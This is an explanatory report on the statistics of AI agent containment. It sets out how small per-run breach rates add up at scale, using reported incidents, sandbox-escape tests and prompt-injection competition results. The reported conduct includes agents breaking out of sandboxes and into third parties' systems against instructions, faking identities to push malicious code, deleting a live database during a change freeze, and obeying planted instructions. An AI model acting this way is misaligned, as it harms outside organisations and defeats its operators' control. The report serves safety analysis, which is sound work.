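# How small breach rates add up when AI agents run by the billion

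## What is containment of an AI agent, and what does the argument say?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents now work with real files, accounts and networks, so the companies that build and run them put technical limits, called containment, on what each agent can reach or change.

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, by the cryptographer Green (2026), describes a series of containment failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the most serious one, OpenAI's agents ended up inside another company's systems. One argument about such failures is that if every task an agent takes on carries even a tiny chance of failure, some failures are almost certain over billions of tasks, so safety cannot rest on preventing every one. The argument depends a good deal on what counts as a task, a failure and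 safety.

### Agents, runs and sandboxes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks by interacting with the world on their own, and notes that the model is only one component. Ordinary program code, known as scaffolding, passes the model's proposed action to a tool and returns the result to the model, which then proposes its next action. A long task can take hundreds of these turns.

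Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent reads the code, edits a file, runs the test and tries again until the test passes or the agent gives up. This is one run, which means one agent working on one task from start to finish. Ten agents working on the same task make ten runs, and so does one agent working through ten tasks in turn. The unit is rough because a two-minute run counts the same as a two-day run, even though the longer one offers many more chances for something to go wrong.

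The programmer wants to keep the agent away from the shop's customer records, so the agent works in a sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a sandbox as an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The programmer's sandbox lets the agent edit one folder and contact one server, which supplies software packages. Real products use similar sandboxes. *How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic engineering article from May 2026, says the sandbox for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, lets the agent read files and write inside its workspace, but blocks the network by default. Evaluators also use sandboxes to test models. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes them as places where evaluators can observe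 a model while avoiding real-world harm.

Forms of containment include sandboxes, blocks on network traffic, and login credentials with few permissions. These limit what an agent is able to do. Anthropic contrasts them with supervision, in which a person or a program watches what the agent does and steps in. Training and written instructions change only what a model tends to do. A hard limit doesn't depend on anyone's motives. For example, a password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak out of it, whether the threat is a careless user, a model that finds an unexpected workaround, or an attacker.

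Limits on which systems an agent can reach have to come with limits on what it may do there. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of a gym-booking agent whose permissions specified which booking service it could call but didn't limit whose reservation it could act on.

### How a breach starts

A breach is a run in which an agent reaches or acts on something its operator meant to keep out of reach. An opening is a flaw, misconfiguration or excess permission that could let an agent exceed its limits. An opening can go unnoticed for years without a breach, and closing it does not undo breaches that have already happened.

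Some breaches start with the agent, which meets an obstacle and looks for a way round it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes an internal OpenAI model that spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could publish a proposed code change on a public site, against an explicit instruction. Nobody had attacked the model or asked it to escape. The article also reports OpenAI's disclosure that the sandbox flaw behind its most serious incident was not new, and that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. The agents had improved while the flaw stayed the same. Because the chance of a breach depends on both the agent and its limits, a sandbox that contained an older model may not contain a newer one.

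Other breaches happen because the operator leaves an opening by mistake. In the shop, the programmer might forget that the folder holds a password for the live database. Ezell and colleagues list excess tool access among the common conditions for trouble and cite a user who gave an agent remote access to a computer, which the agent then altered until it stopped working. Large companies make such mistakes too. By Green's account, OpenAI's staff noticed odd agent activity in late May 2026 but did nothing until early July, when the agents' traffic crashed a server. They then rebuilt the server without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks.

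The remaining route is prompt injection. An outsider plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or the notes that come with a software package, and the agent follows them as if they were part of its task. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Ezell and colleagues cite security testers who extracted a user's sensitive information from Microsoft's office assistant using instructions hidden in an email.

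The instructions can also come through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, Anthropic's testers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but asked it to send credentials to an outside address. The testers repeated the prompt 25 times, and the agent complied 24 times. A tiny average breach rate can therefore include a few runs in which a breach is very likely, along with a great many in which there is almost no risk.

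These causes often combine. Anthropic describes a case in which an outsider's file in the user's workspace led an agent to send other files from that workspace to an account the outsider controlled. The agent sent them through a server it was allowed to contact because the product could not work without it. Every part of the sandbox worked as its engineers intended, but this was still a breach because the operator never meant a stranger to have the files.

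### Breaches, incidents and harm

An incident is one event that may include several breaches with a common cause or target. In the OpenAI case, agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to a test they were taking. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of agents took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The Institute for Security and Technology cites Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which lists roughly 17,600 separate actions over four and a half days. The case counts as one incident but possibly thousands of breaches. Calculating a rate per run requires the number of breaches, but news coverage mostly gives the number of incidents.

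Much of the literature uses "incident" in a narrower sense. Ezell and colleagues reserve it for events that cause harm, directly or indirectly. They quote the OECD's definition, which lists injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a "hazard". These terms suit a regulator better than they suit the argument from scale, which starts from crossings of a boundary, whether or not they cause harm.

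In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes between agents that break out of their own environment, agents that break into somebody else's, full escape, and infiltration from inside an organisation. Breaking out and breaking in have both happened, and both are breaches in the sense used here. Full escape and infiltration, which are most of what people fear, remain hypothetical. O’Rahilly and Kaviani make a similar distinction in their experiments, recording separately whether a model reaches outside a weakened sandbox and whether it misbehaves once there.

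The harm an agent does can sometimes be undone. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, after the founder using it had told it eleven times to change nothing. Kiteworks' *Your AI Agent Will Eventually Misbehave. Can You Stop It?* reports the loss of records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent said the data could not be recovered, but the founder recovered it by hand.

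### The argument step by step

With these terms fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. The breach rate, meaning the probability that a single run contains a breach, is above zero.
2. Exposure, meaning the number of runs over the period considered, is very large.
3. Runs vary enough that they do not all share one fate.
4. So it is nearly certain that some run will contain a breach.
5. So operators must build systems that survive breaches.

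Anthropic accepts the first premise for one large class of safeguards, writing that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. As a rough measure of exposure, if one in ten of them started a single agent run each week, there would be about 3.6 billion runs a year.

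People tend to leave out the premise that runs vary. If a single hidden fact settled the outcome of every run, a billion runs would be no more informative than one. When runs are independent and each has a probability p of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows.

The last step, from near-certain breaches to systems that survive them, also assumes that breaches can do damage worth guarding against and that operators will keep running agents at scale. Operators can choose not to. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos Preview model had too large a "blast radius", the damage that one failure could do, and did not release it generally. Where agents do run at scale, the security company Sophos already gives the conclusion as practical advice, telling its readers to assume that attackers will get past the model's own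 defences and to limit the damage with controls outside the model.

The website Live in the Future puts numbers on the argument. It uses a rate of one escape in 47,002 runs, taken from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. At that rate, a thousand agent sessions a day would produce about 8 escapes a year, and ten million a day would produce about 77,655. The site then prices each escape at $4.88 million, IBM's average cost for a corporate data breach, and arrives at $379 billion a year. The escape counts follow if the rate is right, but the dollar total is unsound because it assumes that every escape does as much damage as a typical corporate data breach, and many escapes harm nobody.

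### Three meanings of "perfect"

When people say that containment must be perfect, they may mean that no breach ever happens. They may also mean only that no breach ever causes serious harm, or only that no harm is ever irreversible. Suppose the shop's agent wipes the order database during a working day, and the staff restore it from a backup that evening. This is a breach and arguably a serious harm, but it is reversible. If the agent instead sends the customers' addresses to a stranger, the harm is irreversible, because the stranger has already seen them.

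The argument applies directly only to the first meaning, "no breach", because its premises cover how often breaches happen, not how much damage they do. It can be adapted to serious harm by replacing the breach rate with the probability that a run causes serious harm. But that probability is smaller, perhaps by a very large factor, and somebody would have to show that it is still big enough to matter. The same is true of irreversible harm. In practice, building a system that survives breaches means giving up on "no breach" and putting the effort into the two weaker standards.

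### Which premises are in dispute

Hardly anyone disputes that exposure is large, but there is more disagreement about whether the breach rate must stay above zero. Some engineers hold that a boundary can be made flawless, at least for a narrow enough task. The computer scientist Newport argues in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that the companies were negligent to equip language-model agents with hacking tools and let them run unwatched for days, and that other designs for AI carry no such risk. A sceptic quoted in Fortune (2026) similarly says that the agents in Anthropic's incidents did what people had told them to do. Newport's and the sceptic's objections concern blame more than frequency, since a breach caused by an operator's negligence is still a breach. But they suggest that the rate depends partly on people's choices and could fall a long way. Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR expects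 upward pressure on the rate. She told Axios that focusing on securing test environments alone is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months.

The argument also needs more than a breach rate above zero. A rate of one in a thousand trillion is above zero, but a breach would still be very unlikely over billions of runs. The argument depends on how the rate compares with the number of runs, so it requires a rough estimate of the rate. Live in the Future acknowledges that its figure comes from tests of hacking ability and that nobody has measured the rate for ordinary work such as scheduling meetings. If that rate were a hundred times lower, its forecast for 100,000 sessions a day would drop from about 777 escapes a year to about 8. Better testing may not settle the matter, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from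 real use, which makes pre-release results a less reliable guide to what happens after release.

The argument assumes that runs do not all succeed or fail together, but events have cast some doubt on this. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Green notes that agents the operator had isolated in separate sandboxes found they could leave instructions for one another in a shared store of software, and that those instructions changed what the recipients did.

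## How does a very small breach rate become a near-certain breach?

The formula for the chance of at least one breach assumes that runs are independent, so that one run's outcome gives no information about another's. A run with breach rate p stays within its limits with probability 1 − p. Two runs both stay within their limits with probability (1 − p)², and N runs all do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one breach is the remainder:

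1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of at least one breach in N runs is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Np). This formula depends only on the product Np, which is the expected count, or the average number of breaches in N runs.

At a breach rate of one in a million, a million runs have a 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%, chance of at least one breach, even though the expected number of breaches is 1. There is a 37% chance of no breach, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more.

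The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller named this idea the "law of truly large numbers" in 1989. Coincider, a blog about coincidences, quotes their wording: "With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen." If something happens to one person in a million on a given day, a country of 300 million people should expect about 300 cases a day. CHANCE, a statistics course, uses the law to argue against putting striking coincidences down to predestination, since a large sample would have produced them anyway. The same arithmetic shows that a rare breach becomes likely when agents run enough times. This use of the law is stricter, because p refers to one kind of event, defined in advance, rather than to anything that might seem outrageous afterward.

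In the table below, each cell has the chance of at least one breach, followed by the expected count in brackets.

| Breach rate per run | 1 million runs | 1 billion runs | 10 billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 63% (1) | over 99.99% (1,000) | over 99.99% (10,000) |
| One in a billion | 0.1% (0.001) | 63% (1) | over 99.99% (10) |
| One in a hundred billion | 0.001% (0.00001) | 1% (0.01) | 9.5% (0.1) |

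A breach is far from certain in the bottom row, even over ten billion runs. In the top row, the chance of a breach is so close to 100% that it no longer distinguishes 1,000 expected breaches from 10,000. Once the expected count passes about 5, the chance is above 99%, and the count is more informative. The percentages also depend on runs being independent, while the expected count does not, because averages add up either way.

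Solving the formula for N gives the number of runs at which the chance of at least one breach reaches a chosen level. It reaches 50% after about 0.69/p runs, 95% after about 3/p and 99% after about 4.6/p. At a breach rate of one in a billion, those are about 690 million, 3 billion and 4.6 billion runs. Going from a 50% chance to a 99% chance therefore takes less than a sevenfold increase in runs.

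The formula also gives the breach rate needed to meet a risk target. Suppose an operator with a billion runs a year wants at most a 1% chance of any breach in that year. Np can then be at most about 0.01, so the breach rate can be at most about one in a hundred billion. Over ten such years, the chance of at least one breach would still be nearly 10%. The rate in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, one escape in 47,002 runs, is about two million times the maximum rate this operator could allow.

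### The same calculation inside a run

An agent takes many actions in a run, and any of them could cross a limit. If each action carries a one-in-a-million risk and a run takes 1,000 actions, the chance of a breach in that run is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000, or about one in a thousand. A billion such runs would contain about a million breaches. To lower the risk per run to one in a hundred billion, the risk per action would have to be about one in a hundred trillion.

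On these assumptions, one run of 10,000 actions carries about the same risk as ten runs of 1,000 actions each. Counting runs therefore understates how fast exposure is growing when runs are getting longer.

A constant risk per action is a simplification. An agent whose work is going smoothly has little reason to test its limits, so the risk probably bunches around obstacles, as it did when OpenAI's internal model spent an hour looking for a way to publish its code change. Several bad actions in one run count as only one breach, so bunching makes p lower than the simple formula gives. But a longer task also tends to have more obstacles, so p should still rise with length.

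The length of tasks that agents can manage is growing quickly. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and they estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. If the number of actions per run grew at the same rate and the risk per action stayed the same, the breach rate per run would also rise about tenfold in a year.

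It probably won't rise by that much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a horizon measures how hard a task is, and that agents typically finish several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. A 27-hour task is therefore not 27 hours of agent activity. The level of the horizon is also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Growth matters more than level for the breach rate, so the stable doubling time is mildly reassuring about using METR's trend here.

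Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that the trend carries over to real work at all. He takes the length of task that models complete 80% of the time and compares extrapolations from METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implies.

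The breach rate depends on what people ask a model to do, and a horizon only describes what it can do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines requests to Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, using an automated classifier to estimate how long each would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request worth an hour or more of human work rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests worth eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. Because these figures count users who sent at least one such request, they don't give the length of an average run, and the sample covers only individual users who had let OpenAI train on their data. Still, people are plainly handing over longer tasks, so p for a typical run is probably rising too, though it is hard to say by how much.

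### How a few risky tasks can supply most of the breaches

When runs carry different risks, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N), where pᵢ is the probability that run i causes a breach. The expected number of breaches is the sum of these probabilities. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to queries sent to a language model, each with its own probability of producing a harmful answer. They observe that much of the risk in real use often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

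The same can happen with agents. The numbers in this example are invented, for an operator with a billion runs a year.

| Kind of task | Runs a year | Breach rate per run | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 900 million | One in a billion | 0.9 |
| Coding | 99 million | One in a hundred million | 0.99 |
| Security testing with hacking tools | 1 million | One in ten thousand | 100 |

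The expected number of breaches is about 102. Security testing accounts for 98% of them but only a thousandth of the runs. The average breach rate is about one in ten million, which doesn't match the rate in any row of the table. If the operator doubled its security testing, the expected number of breaches would nearly double but total runs would rise by only 0.1%, so someone who watched only total runs would miss the change.

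Suppose the operator stops the security testing. The expected number of breaches falls by 98%, from 102 to about 1.9, but the chance of at least one breach falls only from near-certainty to 85%. Judging containment by that chance alone would therefore miss most of the improvement.

An attacker can create a risky group of runs on purpose. In Anthropic's internal exercise, the agent complied with a malicious prompt in 24 of 25 attempts. If an attacker got an equally effective prompt into just 1,000 of a billion runs, we would expect about 960 breaches from those runs. The average breach rate would then be about one in a million even if no other run had a breach.

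The basic formula, which assumes every run is equally risky, can also slightly underestimate the chance of at least one breach when risk varies between runs. If the runs are independent and the formula uses their average breach rate, it never overestimates that chance. Suppose that, out of a million runs, one is bound to contain a breach and the other 999,999 carry no risk. A breach is then certain, but the formula gives 63%.

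### How many runs are there?

A figure in the "billions" can be a measurement, an inference or a forecast. These are easy to confuse, partly because the figures count different things over different periods.

The measured figures for agents are in the millions. OpenAI reports more than 5 million weekly users of Codex. Amplifying's tracker page *OpenAI Codex* counts 5.1 million pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) publicly attributed to Codex on the hosting site GitHub as of 9 June 2026. The number of Codex runs must be much higher, because many runs don't end in a public pull request.

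The estimate of billions of runs a year is inferred from such figures. Five million people using Codex every week make 260 million user-weeks in a year, so Codex alone would pass a billion runs a year if the average user started four runs a week. Four looks modest, given that Johnston and colleagues found that about a third of users outside OpenAI had at least two agents working at the same time at some point during one week in June 2026. Runs of competing agents add to the total. The earlier figure of 3.6 billion runs a year is a weaker inference because it rests on a guess about how many people run agents. A billion runs a year is a reasonable working figure for 2026 and may well be too low.

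The number of agent runs, N, depends heavily on what counts as one. In the same June week, 60.3% of Codex turns (a turn is one request and the work that follows it) used at least one outside tool, compared with 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, OpenAI's ordinary chatbot, which has far more users. Jones and colleagues write that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, but that figure includes every kind of query, and most involve no agent. If chatbots received a billion queries a day and used a tool for a fifth of them, there would be more than 70 billion tool-using turns a year. Many of these might be a single web search, with little opportunity for a breach. Counting them would greatly raise N but lower the average p, so the expected number of breaches might hardly change. An estimate of N is therefore useful only alongside a breach rate for the same kind of run.

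Exposure is growing fast, whatever the right starting figure. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. If runs per user held steady while actions per run doubled, the expected number of breaches would have risen more than tenfold in those five months, even if the risk per action stayed the same. Use is heaviest inside OpenAI, which reports that the top 1% of its own daily users regularly generate more than 60 hours of agent work a day by running several agents in parallel. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures how much the company's researchers use coding agents, valued at the prices an outside customer would pay. Monthly doubling can't last long, since it would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year, and spending is only a loose guide to the number of runs.

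The figure of billions of agents, as opposed to billions of runs, is a forecast. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many AI chips could be built, then estimates how many agents each chip could run at once. It arrives at tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. The hardware could support that many if it ran agents around the clock, but Li and Bye are not sure demand will keep up, and delays in building data centres could also lower the number.

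A forecast of how many agents will run at once has to be converted into a number of runs. If 100 million agents each finished one run an hour, day and night, they would complete about 880 billion runs a year. Keeping the yearly chance of any breach at 1% would require a breach rate of about one in 90 trillion runs.

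## What breach rates have been observed?

No developer appears to have published a breach rate for ordinary agent work. The measured rates come from tests, mostly tests of hacking ability, which developers run to find out how much damage a model could do. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It reviewed its test records in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

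### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which the company's Claude models could have reached the internet. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a developer hides a secret, the "flag", on a machine in a simulated network and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. In six runs, a model got into the real systems of an outside organisation. Four of the six hit the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

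The models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything. Anthropic and its test partner, a company called Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup, and neither knew that the test machines had a live internet connection. The prompt told the models they had no internet access and didn't say which systems they could attack. The models had their usual safety training, but they ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products, because the aim was to measure what they could do unaided.

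In the incident that spanned four runs, the made-up target company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 got stuck in the simulation, found the real company online and took several hundred rows of its data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

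In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found more tests with internet access that the review had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times and, between those attempts, broke into a third party's machine. This brings the total to seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours.

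The true number of breaches was probably higher than seven, because those seven are only the runs in which a model entered somebody's real systems. Anthropic meant to keep the whole internet out of reach, so a run in which a model just looked at a public web page and went back to its exercise would also be a breach in the sense used here.

### How the denominator changes the rate

Live in the Future based its forecast on a rate of one in 47,002, from three incidents in 141,006 runs. Counting six runs instead of three incidents gives one in 23,501, which is the better estimate of p, the breach rate per run.

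After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These included training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that a main agent starts. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

| Records searched | Rate by incident | Rate by run | Breaches expected in a billion runs |
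|---|---|---|---|
| 141,006 hacking-test runs | 1 in 47,002 | 1 in 23,501 | About 42,600 |
| 481 million transcripts of all kinds | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 69 million | About 15 |

The rate by incident fell by a factor of more than 2,500, even though the number of incidents rose from three to four. It fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts to the calculation, not because the models were safer. A breach of this kind had little chance of happening in the added transcripts, since most of them presumably involved no instruction to attack anything. A run with several subagents produces several transcripts, so the rate per run is somewhat higher than the rate of one in 69 million per transcript.

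The right denominator depends on the question. Someone about to start another batch of hacking tests with a similar setup should use the smaller one. Counting only the runs on misconfigured machines would be better still, and would give an even higher rate. The larger denominator is right for estimating how often anything this serious happens across Anthropic's research. Adding the fourth incident to the other three and dividing by 141,006 would be a mistake, because the fourth came from transcripts outside that set.

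Both rates make at least one breach almost certain over a billion runs, so the argument from scale holds with either. But a company could investigate 15 breaches by hand, but not 42,600. Live in the Future's forecast of 77,655 escapes a year would fall to about 30 with the larger denominator.

Both figures are uncertain because they rest on only six or seven cases, and neither measures the rate in ordinary use. Customers rarely tell an agent to break into something, and the public versions of the models have filters that Anthropic says would have blocked the attacks. Both differences suggest that the rate in ordinary use is lower. But customers often deliberately give their agents internet access and working passwords, and those agents read material written by strangers. The rate for ordinary breaches, as opposed to attacks on outside companies, could well be higher than one in 69 million.

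### Openings and what agents do with them

It helps to split the breach rate into two parts:

breach rate = chance of an opening × chance that the agent uses it

If one run in 10,000 has an opening, and agents use such openings 30% of the time, the breach rate is about one in 33,000. The chance that an agent uses an opening depends on its ability as well as its willingness. The flaw in OpenAI's sandbox was also there for earlier models, but they gave up on exploiting it.

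In July, Anthropic put most of the blame on the opening. It said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models arguably had good reason to think everything was simulated. Anthropic has since taken much of that back. Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the model's run, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said it was dealing with real systems in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said.

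Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In 150 runs, the rate was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also gave agents coding tasks, unrelated to hacking, that they could finish only by probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox, and counted the runs in which they tried.

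| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the boundary in coding jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models rank differently in the two columns. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the coding jobs but did serious harm in a third of the hacking exercises. Opus 4.7 has one of the lower rates in the hacking exercise but accounts for four of the seven real breaches, which may be because Anthropic happened to run it more often on the exercise with the unlucky company name. The chance of use isn't a fixed property of a model, so a single test can't measure it. The newer models are a clear improvement on Mythos 5, but in the hacking exercise they are no better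 than Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Anthropic warns against taking the percentages at face value. An automated auditor ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models did serious harm only when they had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. A more recent figure is much lower. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, a September Axios article, that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs in which it couldn't solve the task any other way. The tests may have differed from the earlier ones, so the change of model may not explain the whole drop from Opus 5's 15%.

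The rate of harm in these results is far higher than in the July review. If all 141,006 runs in the review had an open connection, the models used it to attack somebody about once in 23,501 runs. In the replication, Mythos 5 did serious harm four times out of five. The definitions of harm differ a little, but that can't account for a factor of about 19,000. The most likely explanation is that most runs in the review gave the model no reason to look beyond its intended target. In three of the four incidents, the model had first failed to reach or crack that target. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model had taken about 1,800 actions against the permitted target before it found the real company. The replication puts every run in that position from the start. A realistic estimate of how often agents will use an open connection to attack someone therefore has to include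 the chance that they get stuck.

Breach rates also depend on how and when the model is told its limits. Anthropic replayed moments from the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Opus 4.7 kept engaging with the real company's site in about 69% of replays. That fell to 23% when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator's instructions forbade it.

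### The British tests

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, gives a breach rate from tests in which every agent had the opportunity to commit a breach. The institute had switched on internet access and disabled the developers' filters to see what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, or about 8%, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, for a total of 19 actions.

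Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. The institute has found no evidence of real harm and stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. These runs count as breaches here because the institute never meant its agents to act on strangers, but the rate would be zero under a stricter definition.

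The 8% figure has other weaknesses. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. One agent also left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents used, so the ten runs weren't independent.

### Attacks by outsiders

Researchers know much more about prompt injection, because attackers can try it as often as they like. In a 2025 public red-teaming competition, held to expose weaknesses in AI agents, participants made about two million attempts to get the agents to break their rules. About 60,000 (3%) succeeded.

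*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition limited to prompt injection, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. The average is similar to the earlier competition's, but comparing the two doesn't show whether defences improved, because the models, scenarios and attackers were different. The difference between models is more informative, with attacks succeeding 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

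The breach rate also depends on the agent's environment. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The formula for independent trials doesn't fit those numbers. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts, and a success would be almost certain long before the 200th. Evidently the attacks succeeded quickly in some test scenarios and never succeeded in about a fifth of them. Repeated attacks are still dangerous, but extrapolating from a single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent would exaggerate how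 fast the danger grows.

Later models have done better, at least on some tests. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03% of attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. Both rates are worse than Opus 4.6's zero, but the attacker here was a tool that adapted to the model's responses, so the difference probably reflects the attacks more than the models. On a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, The Decoder reports. Opus 5 also had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, though its true failure rate could still be well above zero. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

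These rates are all per attack, and most runs contain no attack. To get the rate per run, an operator has to multiply them by the chance that a run contains one, which is harder to measure. In the earlier example of an attacker who reached 1,000 of a billion runs, a 2% success rate would mean about 20 breaches instead of 960. If the attacker reached ten times as many runs, the same model would have about 200 breaches.

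Agents can also mishandle instructions that nobody meant as an attack. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) added four hazards to simulated office and household tasks. In one example, the user has chosen a new password, and an acquaintance emails to suggest a different one. The other three hazards were planted instructions, requests to change things in an app the task didn't involve, and errors that left it unclear whether an action had gone through.

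With all four hazards present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and that of Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. These aren't breach rates, because the researchers planted the hazards in every such run and an agent can fail a task without crossing any limit. But the hazard that lowered the stronger models' success rates most was a request from someone with no authority over the task. Such requests are common in real inboxes, so tests that contain only deliberate attacks probably miss a good part of the risk.

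### Counts without a denominator

Many of the best-known figures are incident counts that don't include the total number of runs, so they can't be used to calculate a breach rate. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the most careful of these. As of June 2026, it listed 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and 25 of those involved both overstepping and deception. METR believes that most of the 24 cases it took from public documents happened during real use, which makes them more relevant to ordinary work than the results of Anthropic's hacking tests.

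The 44 cases can't be turned into a rate because METR didn't sample them from a known number of runs. Eighteen come from its own tests, where it picked the most interesting from more than 100 cases of successful cheating. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from the reports Anthropic publishes with its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Comparing developers by these counts would make Anthropic look seven times worse than OpenAI, but would mostly measure how much each company discloses.

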